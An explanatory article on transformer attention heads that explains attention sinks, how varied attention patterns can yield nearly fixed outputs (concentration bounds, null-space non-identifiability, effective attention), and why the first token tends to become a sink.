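# Why attention that varies with its input can write a nearly fixed output, and what attention sinks have to do with it

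## What does an attention head compute, and what would make its output "nearly fixed"?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses attention to move information between the words of a text. Each attention layer contains many small units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. For every text, each head computes a new set of weights over the words and uses them to blend information from some positions into others. In many heads, most of the weight goes to a single position, commonly the first, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. A head with a sink may add nearly the same vector, or nearly nothing, across many different texts. How much of attention depends on its input is therefore unclear until we define "fixed", which requires looking at what a head computes.

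### From tokens to a head output

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer of the model then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately, so one token can influence another only through attention.

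Write $x_i$ for the residual stream of token $i$ as it enters an attention layer (most models rescale it first). Each head has three learned matrices, which turn $x_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together determine how much weight token $i$ gives to token $j$. The value vector is what token $j$ contributes in proportion to that weight. In the causal form that *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) sets out, the weights are

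$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights of each token sum to one. A head therefore cannot decline to attend: weight that it withholds from one position must go to another. The sum stops at $i$ because of causal masking, the rule in language models that a token sees itself and earlier tokens but never later ones. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the first token accordingly sees only itself, while every later token can attend back to it, an asymmetry that matters for why sinks form there.

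The head output is the average of the visible value vectors, weighted by the attention pattern:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j .$$

An output matrix $W_O$ then maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds $W_O o_i$ to $x_i$. In textbook descriptions, the layer stacks the outputs of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so we can study what one head writes in isolation.

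The input enters this calculation through both the attention weights and the value vectors, and either can stay fixed while the other varies. A head that always puts its full weight on the preceding token has a fixed attention pattern, but what it writes to the residual stream changes with that token. Conversely, if all the visible value vectors equal one vector $c$, the output is $c$ whatever the weights are, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector. The formula in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* suggests a less extreme case. Since $W_V$ is linear, the head output equals $W_V$ applied to a weighted average of the $x_j$, and that average may shift a good deal with little effect on the output if it shifts in directions that $W_V$ largely discards.

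### Sink tokens and their attention maps

An attention map shows one head's weights as a grid, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. Causal masking leaves the upper right half empty. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows similar grids for LLaMA2-13B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, but plots the raw scores $s_{ij}$, averaged over the heads of a layer, instead of the weights. The prompt opens a set of multiple-choice questions about machine learning. After the first few layers, the first token's column stands out because its scores are slightly positive, while most of the others are negative.

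After the softmax, that modest difference gives one token nearly all the weight. Suppose the first token has a score of 1 in some row and nine other visible tokens have a score of −5 each. The first token receives $e^{1}/(e^{1}+9e^{-5})$, or about 98 per cent of the weight. When most rows look like this, the map shows a vertical stripe down its first column. Such maps are common. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads.

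Definitions of a sink differ on whether the token must carry little information. Su and colleagues require that it receive a large weight and carry little information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, require only the weight: position $s$ is an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of attending tokens if $A_{is} \ge 1-\epsilon$ for every token $i$ in the set. They also use a graded measure, the average weight that the position receives, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads the same way. The definition by weight alone seems better here, because it lets us measure how much information a sink carries instead of assuming that it carries little.

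### Fixed across what, in what respect, and at what level?

Defining "fixed" involves at least three choices. One is whether to compare a head's outputs within a text or across texts. A head may write the same vector to every token of one text and a quite different vector to every token of the next, so that its output is fixed within a text but not across texts. In one experiment, Fesser and colleagues trained a small model to do this by having it pick out one input token and add a rotated copy of that token's vector to every position. The common term for writing one position's non-negligible value to many tokens is broadcast, which does not imply that the vector is the same for every input.

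Another choice is whether to measure direction or length. If $v_s$ is constant, the sink's contribution to the head output, $A_{is}v_s$, has a constant direction, but its length is proportional to the sink's weight, $A_{is}$. In the example above, raising the number of competing tokens from nine to 99, at the same scores, lowers that weight from 98 to about 80 per cent. The contribution becomes roughly a fifth shorter but keeps the same direction, so the change would appear in a measure based on distances but not in one based on angles.

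Finally, one has to say which quantity is supposed to be fixed: the sink contribution, the output of the whole head, or the summed output of all the heads in a layer. Sun and colleagues separate the sink contribution from the remainder by splitting the sum over positions:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in C} A_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} A_{ij}v_j ,$$

where $C$ contains the sink tokens. On the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks in LLaMA2-7B are the word "Summer" and the first full stop. Their joint contribution is nearly identical for every token of the text, and Sun and colleagues found it strikingly similar across other inputs as well. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) adds a consistent observation, namely that the value vector of the sink token varies much less than the value vectors of other tokens.

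A head's output can vary even when a sink takes most of the attention weight. If the sink takes 90 per cent of the weight and has a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.09. If the other 10 per cent goes to a token whose value vector has length 5, that token contributes a vector of length 0.5 and so determines most of the output. Even if one head's output is fixed, the layer's output may still vary because other heads' outputs can change from word to word.

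### An average plus a deviation

To say how nearly fixed an output is, one can collect it over many tokens or texts and write each instance as an average plus a deviation, $o = \bar o + \delta$. The deviations average to zero by construction, so the mean squared length of the output divides without remainder into the squared length of the average and the mean squared length of the deviation. The deviation share is the second part as a fraction of the whole:

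$$D = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|o-\bar o\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2 = \|\bar o\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|o-\bar o\|^2 .$$

It ranges from 0, for an output that never changes, to 1, for an output with no constant part. Four sets of four small vectors show how it behaves.

| Four outputs | Average | Mean squared deviation | Mean squared length | Deviation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
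| (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0), (9, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 | 101 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), (6, 0), (10, 0), (14, 0) | (8, 0) | 20 | 84 | 0.24 |
| (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The top two rows have the same deviations. The share is 0.01 in the top row and 1 in the second only because every vector in the top row also contains the large common part (10, 0). So even when the share is low, the deviation may carry everything a later layer uses. The share also doesn't depend on the overall size of the vectors. Dividing the second row by a thousand leaves its share at 1, although the head would then write almost nothing. Detecting such a near-zero output, called a no-op, requires reporting the output's length along with the share. In the third row, the vectors all point in the same direction and differ only in length. If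 the first two vectors of the last row come from one text and the last two from another, the share is 0 within each text and 0.5 across both.

Fesser and colleagues use a closely related ratio for vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. They compute the fraction of an attention layer's squared output that is common to all the tokens of an image. Apart from a small constant they add for numerical stability, this fraction is one minus the deviation share within an image.

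The deviation can itself be traced to the two routes by which the input enters. For average weights $\bar A_{ij}$ and average value vectors $\bar v_j$,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}v_j - \sum_j \bar A_{ij}\bar v_j = \sum_j (A_{ij}-\bar A_{ij})\,v_j + \sum_j \bar A_{ij}\,(v_j-\bar v_j).$$

The first sum on the right is zero if the weights are the usual ones, and the second is zero if the value vectors are the usual ones. The baseline $\sum_j \bar A_{ij}\bar v_j$ equals the average output only when weights and values are uncorrelated. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) applies a decomposition of this form to trained models. Its baseline depends on which words the text contains, so it is not one constant vector. The paper measures the departure from this baseline as one minus the cosine of the angle between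 the output and the baseline. In GPT-2, on ordinary web text, the departure averages 0.29, with 0.18 coming from unusual weights and 0.11 from unusual values.

None of these quantities measures whether the model needs the deviation or the average, so researchers test this by intervening on the running model. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero to see how much the model's performance suffers. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which removes only the variation. The two can give opposite results. Sun and colleagues applied both to massive activations, which are extremely large single entries in the residual stream, typically at a sink token. In LLaMA2-7B, setting just four of these entries to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average values left it at 5.47, so the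 model's predictions depended on the entries but not on their variation. Ablation has its own pitfalls, but this contrast shows that a component can be useful even if its output is constant.

### The claim and three ways to read it

The claim at issue is that the input-dependent part of attention is small. Adler and colleagues state a version of it when they review earlier work in which engineers trained models with random or fixed attention patterns and lost little performance. They conclude that much of attention's dependence on its input is unnecessary for task performance. But a model trained with input-dependent weights may still use them heavily, even if another model can learn to do without them. Even for an ordinary trained model, the claim can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

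On the fixed-pattern reading, a head's attention weights could be the same for every text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* on six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, older language models that read a text in both directions at once. They replaced every head's attention pattern with its average over a body of text, trained a small classifier on top of the otherwise frozen model, and compared scores on six language tasks. Scores fell by an average of 8 per cent in relative terms, and the stronger models tended to lose more. The value vectors still came from each text, so the result does not show that the heads' outputs are fixed. The preceding-token head's output also varies with the text, despite its unvarying pattern.

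The fixed-output reading is about the vector that a head writes, regardless of what produced it. A small deviation share or a harmless mean ablation would support this reading. Fesser and colleagues ran a similar test on pretrained vision transformers, where the sink writes a substantial vector in some heads. Replacing the sink's value vector with that of a sink from another image changed the final representations much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. This supports a fixed sink contribution in the heads they tested. Setting the vector to zero changed the representations substantially, so the contribution did have an effect.

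A head is removable if the model performs as well without it. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, set the outputs of selected heads to zero in 14 language models. On average, they could zero more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1 per cent of the original. They selected the heads separately for each input, so a head that was inactive on one question might be active on the next. An inactive head is usually called dormant, a term that describes it only on a given input. The most reliable sign of a dormant head was a short output vector relative to those of other heads in its layer. Heavy weight on the first token was a less reliable sign and missed more than 7 per cent of inactive heads on average, in part because a head can also write almost nothing by spreading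 its weight over several tokens with tiny value vectors. A removable head doesn't necessarily have a fixed output, because it may write something different for every text and still be dispensable if another head supplies the same information.

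## How can different attention patterns produce almost the same output?

A head's output depends on its attention weights only through the average they form, so two very different sets of weights can give nearly the same output. To see when this happens, take one token, hold the visible value vectors still, and compare two attention patterns with weights $A_j$ and $A'_j$. Both sets of weights sum to one, so whatever some positions gain, others must lose. If $m$ is the total weight that moves, then

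$$o' - o = \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\,v_j = m\,(u_{+} - u_{-}),$$

where $u_{+}$ is the average value vector of the positions that gain weight, each counted in proportion to its gain, and $u_{-}$ is the same average for the positions that lose weight. Going from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3), for example, moves a total weight of 0.2. The first and third positions lose equally and the fourth gains, so the output shifts by 0.2 times the difference between the fourth value vector and the midpoint of the first and third.

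The output changes little if little attention weight moves, or if the value vectors involved are close together. It can also change little when a lot of weight moves between very different value vectors, provided that the weighted average of the vectors losing weight happens to match that of the vectors gaining it. An attention sink keeps $m$, the amount of weight that moves, small.

### Concentration on a sink

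Suppose the sink $s$ has weight $1-\epsilon$ and the other positions share the remaining $\epsilon$. Subtracting the sink's value vector from the head output gives

$$o - v_s = \sum_{j \ne s} A_j\,(v_j - v_s), \qquad \|o - v_s\| \le \epsilon\,\max_{j}\|v_j - v_s\| .$$

The weights in the sum add up to $\epsilon$, so the output's distance from the sink's value vector $v_s$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest distance from $v_s$ to any other value vector. If the sink has 99 per cent of the weight and every other value vector is within 5 units of $v_s$, the output stays within 0.05 units of $v_s$ however the head distributes the last 1 per cent. If two patterns each give the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the moved weight $m$ is at most $\epsilon$, so their outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest distance between any two value vectors.

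Fesser and colleagues prove a similar bound, but they compare the output with the sink contribution $A_{is}v_s$ instead of $v_s$. They show that the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of the longest value vector. Their bound leaves out the small changes in the length of the sink contribution as the sink's weight varies, which the bound above includes.

Both bounds contain two factors, so a small $\epsilon$ doesn't ensure a small bound if the other factor is large. This may partly explain why attention weights are a poor guide to importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Serrano and Smith (2019) in which removing tokens with high weights from a model's attention often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes ruined the prediction.

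So far the value vectors have stayed the same, as they do when we ask what a different pattern would have produced on the same text. Across two texts they change as well. If the sink's value vector is $v_s$ in one text and $v'_s$ in the other, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|o - o'\| \le \|v_s - v'_s\| + \epsilon R + \epsilon' R',$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the largest distances from the sink's value vector in each text. Strong concentration thus leaves one main thing to check, namely whether the sink's value vector is the same from text to text.

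The softmax makes such concentration easy to maintain. If $n$ other positions are visible and each has a score $g$ below the sink's, the sink's weight is

$$A_s = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-g}} .$$

With 1,000 competitors, gaps of 10, 12 and 15 give the sink weights of about 0.957, 0.994 and 0.9997. At gaps this large, the exact scores hardly matter. Moving the gap from 12 to 11 or 13 only changes the weight from 0.994 to 0.984 or 0.998. The same one-point change has a far larger effect at a gap of about 6.9, where it moves the weight from one half to 0.27 or 0.73. The derivative of the weight with respect to the gap is $A_s(1-A_s)$, which is largest when the weight is one half and approaches zero as the weight approaches one. A head can therefore compute noticeably different scores for every text and still produce almost the same pattern, while the gap stays large.

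A single high-scoring competitor can break this stability. When the gaps differ, the sink's weight is $1/(1+\sum_j e^{-g_j})$, so if one token matches the sink's score while the other 999 remain 12 below, the sink's weight drops to about one half. A head can use this to respond to particular inputs. The gap a sink needs to hold 99 per cent of the weight also grows with the length of the text, from 11.5 against 1,000 competitors to 16.1 against 100,000. A head with a fixed gap of 12 would give its sink only 62 per cent of the weight in the longer text.

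Fesser and colleagues describe how a model can create a large gap between the sink's score and the others. In their simplest construction, the head's query and key matrices together respond to a single direction in the residual stream, with strength $\sigma$. The attending token has a component of size $\lambda$ along that direction, and the sink token's vector points along it with length $\gamma$. The sink's score is then $\lambda\sigma\gamma/\sqrt{d_k}$. For $d_k = 64$ and $\lambda = 2$, a score 12 above competitors at zero requires $\sigma\gamma = 48$. This could come from a strength of 1 and a sink vector of length 48, or from a strength of 12 and a sink vector of length 4. Fesser and colleagues suggest that the first option, with its very long vector, may explain massive activations. They present both options as sufficient, but don't claim that training always finds one of them.

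### Positions with similar value vectors

Moving a large attention weight barely changes the output if the positions that lose and gain it have nearly the same value vector. If a total weight $m$ moves among positions whose value vectors are all within a distance $r$ of one another, the output changes by at most $mr$. For example, in models that feed word order only into the queries and keys, two occurrences of the same word have identical value vectors in the first layer, so a head there can shift all its weight from one to the other without changing its output.

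Attention can also move from one sink to another while the output stays almost the same. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start from a row of mask tokens and fill in the text over many steps. These models have no causal masking, so no position is always the default sink. The sink moves between steps, often to a token that is still masked, and the vertical stripe in the attention map shifts to a different column.

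Zhang and colleagues compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens with those of 10,000 ordinary tokens in each of two models. The mean length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. Two vectors of length 2.36 can be at most 4.72 apart, while two of length 7.60 can be up to 15.2 apart. Moving attention from one sink to another is therefore likely to change the output much less than moving it between ordinary tokens. But the sinks' value vectors are still 30 to 40 per cent as long as the ordinary ones, which is not close to zero, and their lengths don't show whether they point the same way.

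As a remedy for moving sinks, Zhang and colleagues added a dedicated sink token that attends only to itself but that every other token can attend to. In models with about half a billion parameters, placing this token at the end of the text instead of the start changed scores on five benchmarks by about two points at most. The two versions were separately trained models, so this is not a direct test of one head's output, but it suggests that a sink's location matters little if its content is the same. The added token raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 35.2 to 48.9. This suggests that the moving sinks were not perfect substitutes for one another, although a dedicated token might also help by letting the mask tokens carry other information.

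### Cancellation and the null space

Different attention patterns can also produce the same output when value vectors cancel. For example, four positions might have the value vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The weights (½, ½, 0, 0) give an output of zero because the first two vectors cancel, and the weights (0, 0, ½, ½) give zero because the last two do. The two patterns put their weight on entirely different positions, and all four value vectors are different. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but it can produce (0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001), which also gives zero, as does every other weighted average of the two patterns.

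In general, a head's output for one token is $aV$, where $a$ is the row vector of that token's attention weights and $V$ is the matrix whose rows are the value vectors. Adding a row vector $z$ to $a$ leaves the output unchanged exactly when $zV = 0$, which means that $z$ is in the left null space of $V$. In the example above, adding $z = (-½, -½, ½, ½)$ turns the first pattern into the second.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this to show that a head's output does not generally determine its weights. The rank of $V$, which is the number of independent directions that its rows span, cannot exceed $d_v$, the number of entries in a value vector. If the head sees $n$ tokens, the left null space therefore has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. The new weights must sum to one, so the entries of $z$ must sum to zero, which removes at most one dimension.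 The new weights also cannot be negative, but since the softmax makes every original weight positive, a small enough multiple of $z$ always keeps them positive. So whenever $n$ exceeds $d_v + 1$, infinitely many patterns give exactly the same output. In BERT's base model, where $d_v$ is 64, a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 dimensions of such changes.

Real value vectors can be redundant well before this limit. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) built a model with 512 entries in each value vector. Its null space could in principle have stayed empty up to 512 tokens, but it did so only up to about 380. They suggest that words that occur together have related vectors, so in a long text some value vectors become combinations of others.

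A strong sink limits how large these changes can be, because no position can lose more weight than it has, and the positions other than the sink have very little. The exception, which Brunner and colleagues note, is a change in which only the sink loses weight. This requires the sink's value vector to be a weighted average of the others. For example, if we add a fifth position with value vector (0, 0) to the four above, the head can write zero either by attending only to the new position or by giving each of the original four a quarter of the weight.

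The null-space result shows that some changes in attention leave the output unchanged, but not that the changes a trained head actually makes from text to text are among them. With 1,000 tokens and 64 entries per value vector, the changes that don't affect the output span at least 935 dimensions. Yet moving a weight of 0.1 from one token to another still changes the output by 0.1 times the distance between their value vectors, however long the text is.

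According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found attention patterns very different from the learned ones that led to identical predictions. But their models were older recurrent networks with an attention layer added. An unchanged prediction is also weaker evidence than an unchanged head output, because later parts of a model can discard differences in what the head writes.

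Exact cancellation is also fragile. If a head gives equal weight to two tokens with value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), raising one token's score by 0.1 changes the output from zero to a vector of length 0.05. For a sink whose score is 12 points above those of 1,000 other tokens, raising the gap by 0.1 changes the sink's weight by only about 0.0006. A sink can also have the same short value vector in every text, whereas cancellation requires weights that balance the particular value vectors in each one.

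A small experiment by Fesser and colleagues fits this reasoning. They trained one attention head on random vectors to return zero for about half of its inputs and return the rest unchanged. The head could have produced the zeros by cancellation. In every run they report, training instead produced a token with a value vector close to zero, and the inputs that required a zero output attended to it. This is evidence that sinks are easier to learn than cancellation in one simple, artificial task, but language models may still use cancellation.

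When a head does attend strongly to a sink, the other positions have little power to cancel what the sink writes. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, they can contribute a vector of length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. For the output to have length $\delta$ or less, Fesser and colleagues show that the sink must satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink gets 96 per cent of the attention weight, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.094. So when a head puts nearly all its attention on a sink and writes almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be short.

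### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of an attention pattern that has no effect on the output. They split the weights into a component inside the left null space and a component at right angles to it:

$$a = a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp}, \qquad a^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad aV = a^{\perp}V .$$

They call $a^{\perp}$ the effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, describe how to compute it from the singular value decomposition of $V$, which factors the matrix into independent directions with a strength for each. Projecting the weights onto the directions over positions whose strength is zero gives $a^{\parallel}$, and subtracting that from the weights gives $a^{\perp}$. Two patterns with the same output differ only by a vector in the null space, so they have the same effective attention.

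In BERT's middle layers, the raw attention weights peak at [SEP], a token that marks the end of each segment of text. Earlier researchers had used gradients to argue that this attention generally does nothing. When Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the peak disappeared. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, as the dimension count predicts, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In one head they examined closely, the weight on both [SEP] and [CLS], the token that opens every BERT input, lay almost entirely in the null space.

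Sun and Marasović tested this more widely by training BERT on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, and using an automatic classifier to sort the attention maps by shape. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the share of maps with a purely vertical stripe fell from 27.9 per cent under raw attention to 11.5 per cent under effective attention. On MRPC, a paraphrase test, it fell from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent. In the final layer, [SEP] lost its dominance on all but one of the tasks, but [CLS] kept about the same weight, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had seen in their single example. The difference may come from training, because BERT classifies from the [CLS] token and so learns to put information the task needs there.

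The size of the MRPC result is puzzling because Brunner and colleagues report that examples in its development set average 58 tokens, and at that length raw and effective attention should usually coincide. They would differ if Sun and Marasović had padded the inputs to a common length with dummy tokens, whose value vectors enlarge the null space. In that case, part of the drop would reflect the padding rather than redundancy in the text.

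A low effective weight also does not prove that a sink writes little. A sink whose value vector is zero has an effective weight of zero, but a sink that supplies most of the output can have a low effective weight too. Suppose 100 tokens all have the same value vector and one of them, the sink, receives 90 per cent of the attention weight. Effective attention spreads the output evenly over every position that could have supplied it, so the sink's effective weight is only 1 per cent even though it supplied 90 per cent of the output. The length of the sink contribution measures more directly how much the sink writes.

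Critics have also objected that effective weights can be negative or larger than one, so they no longer describe an average. With the four value vectors above, the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) become (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). Brunner and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that the signs might be informative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, proposed an alternative called efficient attention, which removes only those null-space changes whose entries sum to zero. The resulting weights still sum to one, but they can be negative, contrary to Naim and Asher's claim. For three positions with the single-number values 0, 1 and 2 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output is 0.03 either way, so the method preserves what the head writes, but it doesn't always produce a valid attention pattern.

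The other objection is that a trained head may be unable to produce the alternative patterns. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a head computes its scores as products of queries and keys, so the full matrix of scores has a rank of at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. Taking logarithms of an attention pattern recovers its scores, up to a constant for each row, so they could check whether a given pattern respects this limit. They tested a classifier with $d_k = 64$ on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review they built 1,000 alternative patterns that left the output unchanged, and every one needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

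This objection makes Brunner and colleagues' theorem less important in practice, but it doesn't mean that each output can come from only one attention pattern. Bhardwaj and colleagues made their alternatives from random combinations of null-space directions, and random matrices almost never have a low rank, so their search would probably have missed suitable alternatives even if many existed. They also conclude that attention weights can still fail to be unique. The objection doesn't affect the concentration bound, which holds for any pattern the head produces.

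### Nearly nothing or nearly constant

Two outputs can be close in absolute terms but differ a lot relative to their length. For example, if a head attends to a sink and two other positions with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), its attention pattern might change from (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) to (0.96, 0.01, 0.03). This shifts a weight of 0.02 between two positions whose value vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the output moves by about 0.028 regardless of the sink's value vector, but the relative change depends heavily on that vector.

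| Sink's value vector | First output | Second output | Distance between them | Distance relative to first output | Deviation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.03, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.03) | 0.028 | 89% | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0.126, 0.01) | (0.106, 0.03) | 0.028 | 22% | 0.014 |
| (2, 0) | (1.95, 0.01) | (1.93, 0.03) | 0.028 | 1.5% | 0.00005 |

A change of 0.028 is small compared with the ordinary value vectors, which have length 1. But with a sink value of (0.1, 0), it is about 22 per cent of the output's length, and the output turns by about 11 degrees. With a sink value of (2, 0), the same change is about 1.5 per cent of the output's length, and the output turns by less than one degree. The deviation share makes the (0.1, 0) case look steadier than the percentage does, because it squares the lengths and measures each output from the average of the two.

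Putting more attention on the sink reduces the relative difference between the outputs only if the sink's value vector is not zero. If the value vector is zero, the output comes entirely from the other positions. Raising the sink's weight from 0.96 to 0.996 while keeping the other weights in proportion then makes both outputs ten times shorter, but they still differ by 89 per cent. If the value vector is not zero, the sink's contribution stays near full size while the others shrink, so the relative difference shrinks too.

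The bounds derived earlier show when the relative difference must be small. Let $R$ be the largest distance from the sink's value vector to any other, and $D$ the largest distance between any two value vectors. For two patterns that both give the sink at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$\frac{\|o'-o\|}{\|o\|} \le \frac{\epsilon D}{\|v_s\| - \epsilon R} \qquad \text{if } \|v_s\| > \epsilon R .$$

Attention weights alone are therefore not enough to show that an output varies little relative to its length. The sink's value vector must also be long compared with $\epsilon R$ and $\epsilon D$. When it is, the head adds almost the same non-zero vector each time and acts as an implicit bias, like the fixed bias vector that many neural-network layers learn. When the sink's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing, which makes it a no-op, but the direction of its small output may change completely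 from one text to the next.

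## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when a text contains nothing that the head responds to. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and a text of 1,000 tokens has none. If every token gets the same score, each receives a weight of 0.001, and the head writes the average of all their value vectors, which changes with the text and may be useless to later layers. If one token with a constant value vector gets nearly all the weight instead, the head writes nearly the same thing each time. This is a reason for a sink to form somewhere, but it doesn't explain why the sink is usually the first token, or how tokens with nothing in common come to attend to the same one.

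### What happens without the first tokens

When a language model generates text, it caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text, and keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that, on a text of 20,000 tokens, this made perplexity jump as soon as the text outgrew the cache and the first tokens were dropped. Putting those tokens back in the cache brought perplexity back to about its earlier level.

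Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" to explain this. Their method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that StreamingLLM discards tokens based only on their position, yet perplexity stays stable over arbitrarily long texts.

Losing the sink probably does so much damage because the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If the sink holds 98 per cent of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by 50. A small mixture of the remaining value vectors then grows 50 times larger and becomes the head's whole output, and this happens in many heads at once. The experiment shows that trained models depend on being able to attend to these tokens, but not whether they need the tokens' keys, which absorb weight, or their value vectors, because deleting a token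 removes both.

### How the first token comes to stand out

Because of causal masking, the first token gives itself a weight of one, so its head output is simply its own value vector. Later tokens average several value vectors, and averaging removes part of what distinguishes them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe this with a simple model. They assume that all value vectors have length one, share a common component of length $\alpha$, and otherwise point in random directions. The expected squared length of the head output is then

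$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o_i\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j A_{ij}^2 .$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both one. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a later token spreads its weight evenly over 64 positions, the expected squared length is about 0.26, which corresponds to a length of 0.51. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the attention output also fell on texts without a special start token, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th. The gap between the first two positions is small, so later components have to amplify it.

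Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether the lack of averaging causes sinks. In Llama-2-7B, they blocked a token in the middle of the text from attending to anything before it and left the attention of later tokens unchanged. The blocked token became a sink. The same intervention also produced a sink in Llama-3-8B.

In another experiment, they multiplied the difference between a token's head output and the average value vector by a constant. This also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same constant did not, so extra length alone is not enough, although Peng and colleagues describe length as the signal that later components detect. The formula above suggests how to reconcile the two findings. Averaging shrinks everything except the common component, so the first token's output is both longer than the others and further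 from the average. The masking experiment is the better guide to ordinary texts, because the constant used for Llama-3-8B was 30, while under the formula even attention spread evenly over 64 tokens shrinks the distinctive part only eightfold.

If this account is right, the first token should also lose its special status when every token in the text is the same, because the average of identical value vectors is that same vector. According to Peng and colleagues, an earlier study by Gu and colleagues found that the sink disappeared in LLaMA and Mistral models on texts made of one repeated token.

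The amplification happens in the MLPs. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues traced it to a few "super neurons", units with unusually large weights in the second layer's MLP. One of them responds strongly to the first token and barely to other tokens. Its output weights are close to zero except in a few coordinates, so its large response produces a massive activation in those coordinates of the residual stream. Attention to the first token rises sharply in the next layer.

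Before each attention layer, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$. If coordinate $c$ is far larger than all the others, the normalised vector and the resulting key are approximately

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_s) \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\, e_c, \qquad k_s \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\, W_K e_c ,$$

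where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $e_c$ is a vector with a one in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand sides contain only learned constants, so the key hardly depends on the text. For example, suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of size one. Dividing by the root mean square turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06. Whatever the small entries say about the text has become very faint.

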